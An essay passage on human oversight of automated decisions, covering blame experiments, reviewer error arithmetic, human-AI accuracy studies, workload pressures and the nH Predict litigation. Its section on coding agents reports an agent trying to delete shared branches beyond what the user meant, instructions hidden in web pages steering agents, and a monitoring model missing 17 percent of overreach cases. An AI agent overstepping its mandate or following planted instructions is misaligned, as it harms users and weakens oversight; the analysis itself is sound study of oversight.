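The same team then tested whether jurors judged a radiologist differently depending on how many times the radiologist had read the scan. In the study, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a missed brain bleed that left the patient with irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75 percent found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read it twice, although the mistake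 and the harm were identical. AJMC (2026) cautions that the result may not predict real trials, and that nobody knows whether a second reading helps when the AI has also missed the bleed.

In an earlier experiment on treatment rather than diagnosis, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and harmed the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) write in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that American experiments of this kind suggest jurors are more likely to hold a physician liable for rejecting the AI's advice. In their own trial, they studied the same question for countries where court-appointed experts decide liability.

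The car and hospital experiments conflict on whether a machine that makes the same mistake protects the human, but they made different comparisons. Drivers were blamed about as much when a machine failed with them as when another human did. Jurors were more lenient toward radiologists when the AI had made the same mistake than when they knew it had been right. Neither set of results supports the idea that automation always adds to the human's blame. For the benefits caseworker, the hospital results suggest that confirming a wrong proposal is safer than overriding a right one, which gives her a reason to confirm when she is unsure.

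People who oversee a system judge their own responsibility differently again. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. After each emergency began, they watched for ten seconds and then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A support system greyed out unsafe actions, leaving a participant with six, four, two or one. The correct action was always available until the last round, in which every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were.

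Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the researchers found no difference among those three groups. The one-action group also made the best decisions, as expected, because their only option was the correct one. Although they felt less responsible themselves, they did not hold the developer or anyone else more responsible.

Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible if they have a meaningful choice. But no choice could have saved the drone in the last round, so participants with several active buttons may have felt responsible for a crash they could not prevent. A designer could therefore make reviewers feel responsible by offering them pseudo-choices, a danger that Faas and colleagues recognise.

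### When blame is fair

People's feelings about blame don't settle who deserves it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sarah Sterz and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for being an effective overseer. The overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, and epistemic access (enough understanding of the situation to act well). She also needs self-control, so that her actions are her own, and intentions that fit the role. The first two are also standard philosophical conditions for moral responsibility.

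Suppose the benefits office from earlier gives its caseworker ten seconds per file.

- **Causal power:** She has some, because she can refuse a cut. If the software simply proposes the same cut again the next morning, she has very little.
- **Epistemic access:** In ten seconds she can compare three numbers and notice a wrong name. She can't ring the employer to ask about a lump sum of back pay, and the payslip isn't on her screen.
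- **Self-control:** At 360 files an hour, she may be clicking out of habit by the afternoon. It is then doubtful that each click expresses a decision.
- **Fitting intentions:** She probably wants claimants to get the right amount. If she only wants to empty the queue, she fails this condition, though her manager may have taught her to.

The reviewer can fairly answer for confirming a cut in the wrong person's file, but not for the back pay. If three claimants complained to her about back pay last month and she told nobody, she deserves some blame for that silence, which is a different fault from clicking to confirm.

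In their 2018 account of meaningful human control, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for the whole arrangement of people and software, called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. The benefits system fails this condition because the claimant's regular wage has not changed, and neither the software nor a caseworker with ten seconds to review the case can respond to that fact. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or running the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. The caseworker doesn't meet this condition, but the manager who set that time limit might, if she knew how the software counted payments. If nobody knew, tracing fails as well, and the office has a reason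 to stop the system before anyone complains.

Some philosophers think there are failures for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004. When a machine learns from experience, its manufacturer and operator may be unable to predict or control what it does, so the usual grounds for holding them responsible disappear. Elish thinks operators may absorb responsibility where such gaps arise.

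Real responsibility gaps are probably rarer than the literature suggests. An engineer wrote the rule that counted back pay as monthly income. Managers at Three Mile Island knew about the clogged pipe, and the Associated Press found that Airbus had known of problems with the sensors since at least 2002. These were ordinary failures to act on information. Even when a system learns, the people who deploy it can know that its behaviour is unpredictable, and they can answer for taking that risk with other people's benefits or lives. Matthias's argument is strongest when the people who deployed the system had no reason to expect the kind of harm that occurred.

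### Negligence, planned blame and bad luck

Some operators deserve the blame they get. A caseworker who has ten minutes per file and a payslip marked "arrears" in front of her, but confirms the benefit cut while watching a film, meets every condition for fair blame. Operator carelessness and bad system design can both matter, and neither excuses the other. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, for example, investigators found software failures, and police said the safety driver had been streaming a show.

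Excusing every operator could plausibly make operators careless too, but the evidence is thin. Awad and colleagues speculate that drivers could learn to leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected if that kept the blame on the machine. They also mention a suspicion that judges rely on risk scores to reduce their own responsibility for releasing somebody. The drone experiment shows that restricted overseers feel less responsible, but it can't show that they take less care, because the support system performed most of the task.

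Blame can also make medical care worse. A radiologist who expects to be treated more harshly for disagreeing with the AI has a reason to defer to it, even when her own reading is better.

Elish writes that an operator may become a crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally", and her cases contain more evidence that this happens accidentally. The certification rules for autopilots would direct blame to the pilot even if nobody at Airbus or the regulator wanted that. Awad and colleagues' participants had no stake in any car company and still blamed the machine less than the human. Intent is easier to suspect at Three Mile Island, where early news stories about operator error drew on press releases from the plant's management and the regulator, both of which hid the extent of the damage from the public. That shows they had an interest in how the accident was explained, though it doesn't prove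 that anyone set out to blame the operators. Air France and Airbus did deliberately blame the pilots in court, but a defence made after a crash is not evidence that they designed the cockpit or the training with that defence in mind.

The best evidence that a company planned to shift blame onto its reviewers would be a warning that they couldn't catch a certain error, followed by a decision to keep their sign-off because it would look good after a failure. If the company publicly blamed an employee while blaming the software in an internal report, that would show it shifted blame deliberately after the failure, but not that it had planned to beforehand. If outsiders with nothing to gain blamed the operator as readily as the company did, and the company examined and corrected its own design once the facts came out, that would be evidence that nobody planned it.

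An arrangement can also begin innocently and become deliberate. Suppose the benefits office checks a sample of old files and learns that its caseworkers miss back pay almost every time. If it then keeps the ten-second limit and still disciplines caseworkers for the cuts they confirm, it is knowingly blaming them for errors they can't catch.

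## Authorization: what a person who approves each decision can catch

When the benefits caseworker opens a file, she reads the proposed cut before she forms her own view. The figures beside it come from the same payroll records the software used, so she has nothing independent to check them against.

The reviewer can confirm the cut with one click. Suppose that to refuse it, she has to choose a reason from a list, write a note and wait for a supervisor to agree. She would then need to be fairly sure of an error before refusing, but the screen doesn't give her enough information to be sure.

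Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Confirming this cut would be automation bias if she had a payslip marked "arrears" open in front of her, but she has no other evidence, so it isn't. Training might teach her to read the payslip, but it won't help if the office never gives her one.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

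A reviewer reduces errors when she catches wrong outputs and increases them when she overrides correct ones. Let N be the number of cases and e the share that the system gets wrong. Let d be the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. The number of errors left after review is

N[e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f]

Suppose the software proposes 10,000 cuts a year and is wrong in 5 percent of them. Suppose also that the caseworkers catch 40 percent of the errors and wrongly refuse 3 percent of the correct cuts. Without review there would be 500 errors. The caseworkers catch 200 of these and miss 300, but they also wrongly refuse 285 of the 9,500 correct cuts. The office ends up with 585 errors, 85 more than it would have without review.

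Review reduces errors only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f, where e is the algorithm's error rate, d is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct outputs they override. With a 5 percent error rate, there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so d has to be more than 19 times f. Caseworkers who refuse 3 percent of correct cuts would have to catch more than 57 percent of the errors. If they can catch at most 40 percent, review reduces errors only if they refuse less than about 2 percent of correct cuts.

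The same caseworkers would be useful with worse software:

| System error rate | Errors without review | Errors after review (d = 40%, f = 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 357 |
| 5% | 500 | 585 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 870 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,440 |

Their break-even point is a system error rate of about 7 percent. If a provider cuts its software's error rate from 10 percent to 5, the office's review can therefore become harmful even if the office changes nothing.

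A caseworker who confirms every decision has d and f both at zero, so the errors stay at 500, though she costs a salary and may take the blame for them. One who overrides at random has d equal to f, and she reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time. Michigan's automated fraud findings were wrong 93 percent of the time, so overriding them at random would have reduced the errors.

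Telling caseworkers to be more suspicious can backfire, because they tend to refuse more correct cuts as well as catch more errors. If they caught 60 percent of errors instead of 40, but also refused 6 percent of correct cuts instead of 3, the total would rise to 770.

The formula assumes that each case has one right answer and that a reviewer who catches an error also corrects it. But a caseworker could refuse the 620 euros and enter another wrong figure. The formula also treats d and f as fixed, when they depend on what kind of errors the software makes, how tired the reviewer is and how long she has.

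It also counts every error equally, which is often unreasonable. A wrongful cut may leave a claimant unable to pay her rent, while a wrongly refused cut costs the office some money. If the office decides that a wrongful cut is five times as bad, the 200 errors caught count for 1,000 points and the wrong refusals for 285, so review is well worth having. The office can defend review on those grounds, but it can't claim that review makes its decisions more accurate.

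Few offices know their own d and f. The caseworkers in the example refuse 485 cuts, or 4.85 percent, but the log does not show which 200 refusals were right and which 285 were wrong. To measure the two rates, the office would need cases with known answers, which it could mix in with the real ones.

### People and AI together in experiments

Experiments more often compare the accuracy of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that they could combine results from different tasks into one estimate.

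People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger, at −0.27, in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as reviewers do. The findings bear directly on authorization because a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output in more than 95 percent of the systems.

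The average hides a sharp division. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI alone was better, adding people produced a loss (g = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with 73 percent accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
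| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In 100 hotel reviews, the AI alone would make 27 errors and people working with it would make 31. In 100 bird images, the AI alone would also make 27 errors, but people working with it would make only 10. The interface and the AI's accuracy were the same in both tasks, so neither easily explains the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

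This is a problem for the usual argument for human review. Organisations tend to buy software for tasks where it does better than their staff, and those are the tasks where human corrections did harm. A reviewer who can check a payslip or make a phone call may still help, because she has information the software lacks. If she only rereads the software's inputs, her corrections will probably do harm, as happened with the hotel reviews.

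Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analyzed experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). AI agents found, selected and coded the papers, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But two nearly separate sets of studies found the same loss, so it is probably not specific to older systems.

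Whether these results count against human review depends on the alternative. When an office must have a caseworker decide, for legal reasons or out of respect for claimants, the alternative is a caseworker without the AI, and the AI improves on that, but when the caseworker is there only to catch errors, the alternative is the AI alone.

A reviewer who can change outputs freely may still change the wrong ones. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment on this in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, published on Oxford Law Blogs. In 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict, from short profiles, how other people had done in a maths test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The two estimates were almost identical, and the students were told that both sources were equally accurate on average.

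When students had to accept the estimate as it stood, 66 percent preferred the model. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points and they were more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. That result was not statistically significant for the model's estimates, so the students' failure to correct large errors is more worrying. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they tended to change them by less. This is understandable, because they had only a short profile to check each estimate against, which doesn't reveal when an estimate is far off.

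### Following a system known to be biased

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested professionals instead of students in an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task.

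About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. Those with AI advice saw the two applicants' characteristics side by side, with plus and minus signs showing how the AI rated each one, followed by an overall grade and the two choices. Overriding the AI took no more effort than following it. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

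Participants followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, participants discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

However, even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more money by following either AI throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They add that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, but their figures only partly support this, since participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much without an AI as with either one.

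The participants often overrode the AI's advice, but this did not protect the applicants. The generic AI influenced the choice in every pair slightly, and across thousands of choices this was enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men. A manager who looked only at how often staff rejected the AI's advice would have thought they were judging independently.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for better guidance on when to override and said they rarely learn how their decisions turn out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers guidance, showing them data on their own performance, and continuously monitoring outcomes.

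### How often reviewers override in practice

Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people is a standard example of human review that rarely changed anything. A job centre clerk entered a person's answers, and the software computed a score and assigned one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. Niklas notes in *Profiling the unemployed* that even the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 preset answers. The software put 2 percent of people in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

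The clerk could accept or refuse the result. Early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that clerks refused it in just under 1 in 100 cases. They accepted it mostly because they lacked the time to consider a case in detail, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. The government eventually decided to scrap the system.

A low override rate can mean that the software is nearly always right, but it also limits the share of errors the clerks can have caught. If they changed 1 percent of profiles and the software was wrong in 5 percent of cases, they caught at most a fifth of the errors, even if every override was correct. If it was wrong in 10 percent, they caught at most a tenth. The clerks' reasons for accepting the results make it hard to believe that they had checked them and found nothing wrong.

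The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected advice far more often than the Polish clerks did. They worked without a queue or a supervisor, and nobody would later ask them to explain their decisions. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, studied the Polish case with quantitative and qualitative methods and groups the influences on clerks' oversight under policy, organisation, profession and technology. Only technology concerns what appears on the screen. At some insurers, staff have had targets for staying close to an algorithm's prediction.

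Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies require. This is slightly too strong as a general claim, because people improved on the AI wherever they were better at the task to begin with. But the objection doesn't undermine his proposal, which is that agencies should have to produce evidence that their planned form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and publish it for review. An agency that did this would find out whether its reviewers improve on the algorithm, as people did with the birds but not with the hotel reviews.

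### Permission prompts in AI agents

Ordinary users have become reviewers through their use of AI agents. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's coding agent originally asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

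A user who is asked to approve or refuse an AI agent's command can read it, but whether it is dangerous often depends on facts that aren't in its text, such as whether a database is a test copy or the one that customers use. The user may also be unable to tell why the agent proposed it. The same command may follow from the user's request or from an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that each such decision should take account of whose authority the agent is using, for what task, and where the content that prompted the action came from.

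Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's own log in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent found matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. A user skimming the approval prompt would have seen a command to delete old branches, which is what she had asked for.

That page reported that users accept 93 percent of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 percent. When the agent presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39 percent of them.

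Users who approve 97 percent of commands could still be reading them, because most commands are harmless. If one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

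Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053. The testers had caught 6 of the 116 it let through, so requiring a person's approval on top of the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The two catch rates do not add up because the testers and auto mode often missed the same commands.

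Anthropic sells this product and published the results to justify removing the prompts, so outside replication would be valuable. The testers worked in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk, and people may be more careful with their own code. Fatigue could explain the decline over a session, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the testers caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, and users who caught three times that share in their own projects would miss most of them.

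Frequent prompts lose value because nearly all of them are false alarms. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a programmer who answers 100 prompts a day meets a dangerous one about once every two working weeks. Each prompt takes the same effort to read properly, and the programmer nearly always finds nothing wrong. Many users have stopped making that effort. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. Asking users to approve every command may therefore lead them to stop reviewing commands individually.

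### Judgement first

An office can get more from a reviewer by having her record her own answer before she sees the system's. The benefits caseworker would read the income records and enter the payment she thinks is right before the software shows its 620 euros. She has to look again if the two figures differ. A match gives the office some evidence that she agreed with the software rather than deferring to it.

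There is reason to expect that asking reviewers for their own answer first will help. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that direct answers from AI were associated with growing reliance over time, after which people missed even obvious errors. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) mentions "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that prompt people to think before accepting a recommendation. Asking for an answer first is one such feature. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several of these features in 2021 and found less overreliance than with explanations alone, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

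The bigger drawback of judgement-first review is the time it takes. Confirming 10,000 cuts at ten seconds each takes about 28 hours. If working out each payment independently takes five minutes, the same cases take about 833 hours. If an office introduces judgement-first review without adding staff, caseworkers will probably rush their first judgements or enter whatever figure they expect the software to produce.

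The design also relies on the reviewer being good at the task. Someone who can spot fake hotel reviews only 55 percent of the time is close to guessing, and committing to a guess may make her more reluctant to accept a correct output, which would raise f. If the payslip is missing from the file, the caseworker will make the same mistake as the software.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

An office could instead let the software's high-confidence decisions take effect and send only the uncertain ones to a person. Suppose the software marks 1,000 of its 10,000 cuts as uncertain, and these contain 300 of the 500 errors. The caseworkers still catch 40 percent of errors and wrongly refuse 3 percent of correct cuts, so they catch 120 of the 300 errors and add 21 of their own. That leaves 180 errors they missed, the 21 they added and 200 that nobody reviewed. The total is 401, compared with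 500 without review and 585 when they reviewed everything. Review now removes more errors than it adds because errors are more common among the cases the caseworkers see.

They would also have far fewer cases, so spending five minutes on each would take 83 hours in total. The uncertain cases may be harder, so they might make more mistakes on them. In this example, the benefit would not disappear until they wrongly refused 17 percent of the correct cuts they saw.

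Lenders already use people in this way. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer credit, proposes adding "special case handling" to the list of roles a human in the loop can have. The researchers' institute, HIIG, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. The project relied on document research, roundtables and expert interviews. These can show that lenders value the role, but not how many bad decisions it prevents.

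The experimental evidence supports this, but only weakly. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The combination did slightly better than either alone, but the result was not statistically significant. In their 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better joint performance (p = 0.031). They call this finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

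This approach misses errors in cases that the software doesn't mark as doubtful. When the rule counted back pay as monthly income, the software had read the number correctly from a payroll record, so it had no reason to mark the case as doubtful, and the cut would have taken effect without review. An office that relies on software to pick the doubtful cases also needs to check a random sample of the others to find errors of this kind.

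### Saving approval for what cannot be undone

A mistake that someone can easily reverse doesn't need a person's approval beforehand. Claude Code's auto mode applies this principle by letting the agent read files and edit those inside the project without any check, since programmers can restore earlier versions. Most other actions go to a second AI model, whose rules are meant to stop actions that destroy data, send it outside or affect other people's systems. When that model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions.

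In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the checking model wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

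The company can accept so many false alarms from the model because a missed dangerous command can do far more harm than a wrong block. In 10,000 commands of which 10 are dangerous, a checker that catches 89 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of the harmless ones would stop about 9 dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones. That ratio is bad if every error counts equally, but after a wrong block the agent usually only has to try again, whereas a deleted database may be gone for good.

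It is less certain whether people pay more attention when they see only a few serious requests. The 39 percent rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but a programmer may reject a plan because she prefers a different approach, which is little evidence that she can spot a dangerous one.

Somebody also has to decide which actions are irreversible, and can easily get it wrong. The furniture wholesaler required approval for payments above 10,000 euros, but a payment of 9,600 euros to a fraudster is just as hard to recover. If the finance director had required approval for the first payment to any new bank account, with the old and new account numbers on the screen, the finance officer would have seen the fraud at the first invoice. She could have rung the timber supplier on its usual number. The rule would also have slightly delayed payments to genuine suppliers who had changed banks.

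## How workload, targets and defaults remove a reviewer's discretion

The new rule about bank accounts would help the finance officer only if she had time to ring the timber supplier. If the wholesaler expected her to clear sixty invoices before lunch, and her manager questioned every payment she held up, she could still refuse an invoice but would rarely do so.

An organisation can leave a reviewer's authority intact but make it difficult or risky to use. It can give her too little time, set her a target tied to the software's output, demand reasons only when she disagrees, or discipline her for overrides that turn out badly. Each of these measures may have a sensible purpose, so managers can introduce them one at a time without deciding that the software's output should be final.

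### The price of an override

Suppose the benefits caseworker thinks there is a probability q that a proposed cut is wrong. Let B be what she gains by stopping a wrong cut, including the blame she avoids, c the extra effort of refusing, and P the penalty for refusing a correct one. Refusing is worthwhile for her if qB is greater than c + (1 − q)P, which means

q > (c + P)/(B + P)

The points in this table are invented, but they show how quickly the threshold rises.

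| Conditions at the office | B | c | P | How sure she must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing takes one click | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| She must also write a note and wait for a supervisor | 10 | 4 | 10 | 70% |
| Her manager also disciplines her for wrong refusals | 10 | 4 | 30 | 85% |
| She also gets no credit for errors she catches | 5 | 4 | 30 | 97% |

If c is larger than B, she has no reason to refuse even when she is certain.

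Having little time limits how sure the reviewer can become, though it doesn't change the threshold. If 5 percent of the cuts are wrong and she sees nothing odd in ten seconds, her estimate of the probability that the cut is wrong, q, stays near 5 percent.

Caseworkers don't make this calculation, and some would reject an algorithm's output on principle, whatever the consequences for them. Still, the formula fits Poland's job centre clerks, who were short of time, feared trouble with their supervisors and almost never rejected a profile.

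### Reasons required only for disagreement

The UK Home Office has used a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which migrants' cases officials should act on. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about the tool and published its findings in 2024. Officials reportedly had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. The Home Office has defended the tool as a rules-based way to prioritise work, with an official reviewing each recommendation.

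Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day and must spend five minutes explaining each one she rejects. If she rejects ten, she finishes 50 minutes later than a colleague who rejects none, even if both read every file with the same care.

Explanations can help developers find faults in the tool and may discourage officials from overriding it out of prejudice. But if officials must explain only their rejections, the Home Office doesn't learn why they accepted the other recommendations. Requiring reasons for every decision would probably fill the files with stock phrases. It would be better to ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances and rejections, and to give officials time to write them. The reported rule makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting one, but it doesn't show how many more recommendations officials would have rejected without it.

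### Keeping to the predicted stay

A target can pressure a reviewer more than paperwork can. The best-known example comes from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans get their public health insurance. NaviHealth manages care after hospital stays for these plans. UnitedHealth Group bought it in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

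NaviHealth's tool nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. It compares the patient with about six million others in a database, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the nH Predict estimate to plan the patient's discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility. By each date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Only a medical director can deny coverage, and UnitedHealth maintains that medical directors do so using Medicare's criteria,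 without relying on nH Predict. About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors in total.

According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If naviHealth measured each coordinator's whole caseload, a coordinator with 20 such patients would have four days to spare in total, and one patient who needed an extra week would use up more than that.

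Such a target would affect coordinators even though they cannot deny coverage. They can use their discretion only to approve more days, and each day beyond the projection takes them further from the target. Referring the patient to a medical director gives the insurer a chance to end the stay. The medical director may never look at the projection, but it could still have influenced which cases were referred. UnitedHealth's claim that only physicians deny coverage could therefore be true even if the tool affected who lost it.

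The timing of reviews could also matter. If each review has a 10 percent chance of ending coverage, a patient who goes through three has a 27 percent chance of losing it. UnitedHealth replies that the coordinator sets the schedule by her own clinical judgement, and that Medicare's rules require periodic assessments anyway. Whether coordinators felt free to depart from the tool's dates depends on how managers treated those who did.

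A proximity target also makes the records unreliable as evidence of the tool's accuracy. If staff keep stays close to the projection, the projection will look accurate regardless of what the patients needed.

Insurers have a legitimate interest in the length of stays. UnitedHealth points out that Congress wanted private plans to help control Medicare's costs, and coordinators with no limits might approve days that patients don't need. But naviHealth could have a physician examine a sample of long stays to look for such days. That would test the coordinators' judgement better than a 1 percent target, which mostly measures whether they agree with the software.

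### What the 90 percent figure measures

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, UnitedHealthcare, covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken was injured, that appeals were made on his behalf and that he had no coverage after the denial, but it denies the central allegations about nH Predict.

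The complaint alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed and that those who did won about 90 percent of the time. Social media posts have misrepresented this as a 90 percent error rate for the AI. The table applies the complaint's figures to a hypothetical 100,000 denials and compares them with the newsletter's figures for prior authorization, in which a plan decides whether to cover care before the patient receives it.

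| | Complaint's rates applied to 100,000 denials | All Medicare Advantage plans, prior authorization, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 100,000 | 3.2 million |
| Appeals | 200 (0.2%) | about 384,000 (12%) |
| Reversals | 180 (90% of appeals) | at least 307,000 (over 80% of appeals) |
| Reversals as a share of all denials | 0.18% | at least 9.6% |

In the first column, nobody has looked again at 99,800 of the denials. Even if every appeal decision was correct, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent.

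Patients who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. Those with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so 90 percent may well be too high for the rest. But some of the patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal, or have no family to do it for them. A reversal also does not always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence then available, because a facility may send missing records with the appeal.

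High reversal rates are also common beyond naviHealth. According to the newsletter, federal investigators found that plans eventually approved about 95 percent of the denied skilled-nursing stays that patients appealed, and 97 percent of those naviHealth had processed. The two-point gap is weak evidence about nH Predict, especially as UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023.

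The reversals still count against the insurers. A company that reverses nine out of ten contested decisions has good reason to check some of the uncontested ones. An independent physician review of a random sample of unappealed denials would produce a figure much closer to an error rate than anything in the complaint.

### What the Minnesota court has decided

No court has found that nH Predict denied anybody coverage. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced most of the plaintiffs' claims, but he let two contract claims proceed, as The Minnesota Star Tribune reported in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). Those two claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealthcare told the newspaper that medical directors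 make them and that its clinical support team uses the tool to plan care.

In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on which documents UnitedHealth had to hand over. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) covers, among other things:

- policies and training for skilled-nursing claims since January 2017, two and a half years before UnitedHealth says it began using the tool
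- documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions, but not its source code, data or rules
- performance evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care, since November 2017
- the internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, and the names of its members
- the savings UnitedHealth expected on this care when it bought naviHealth

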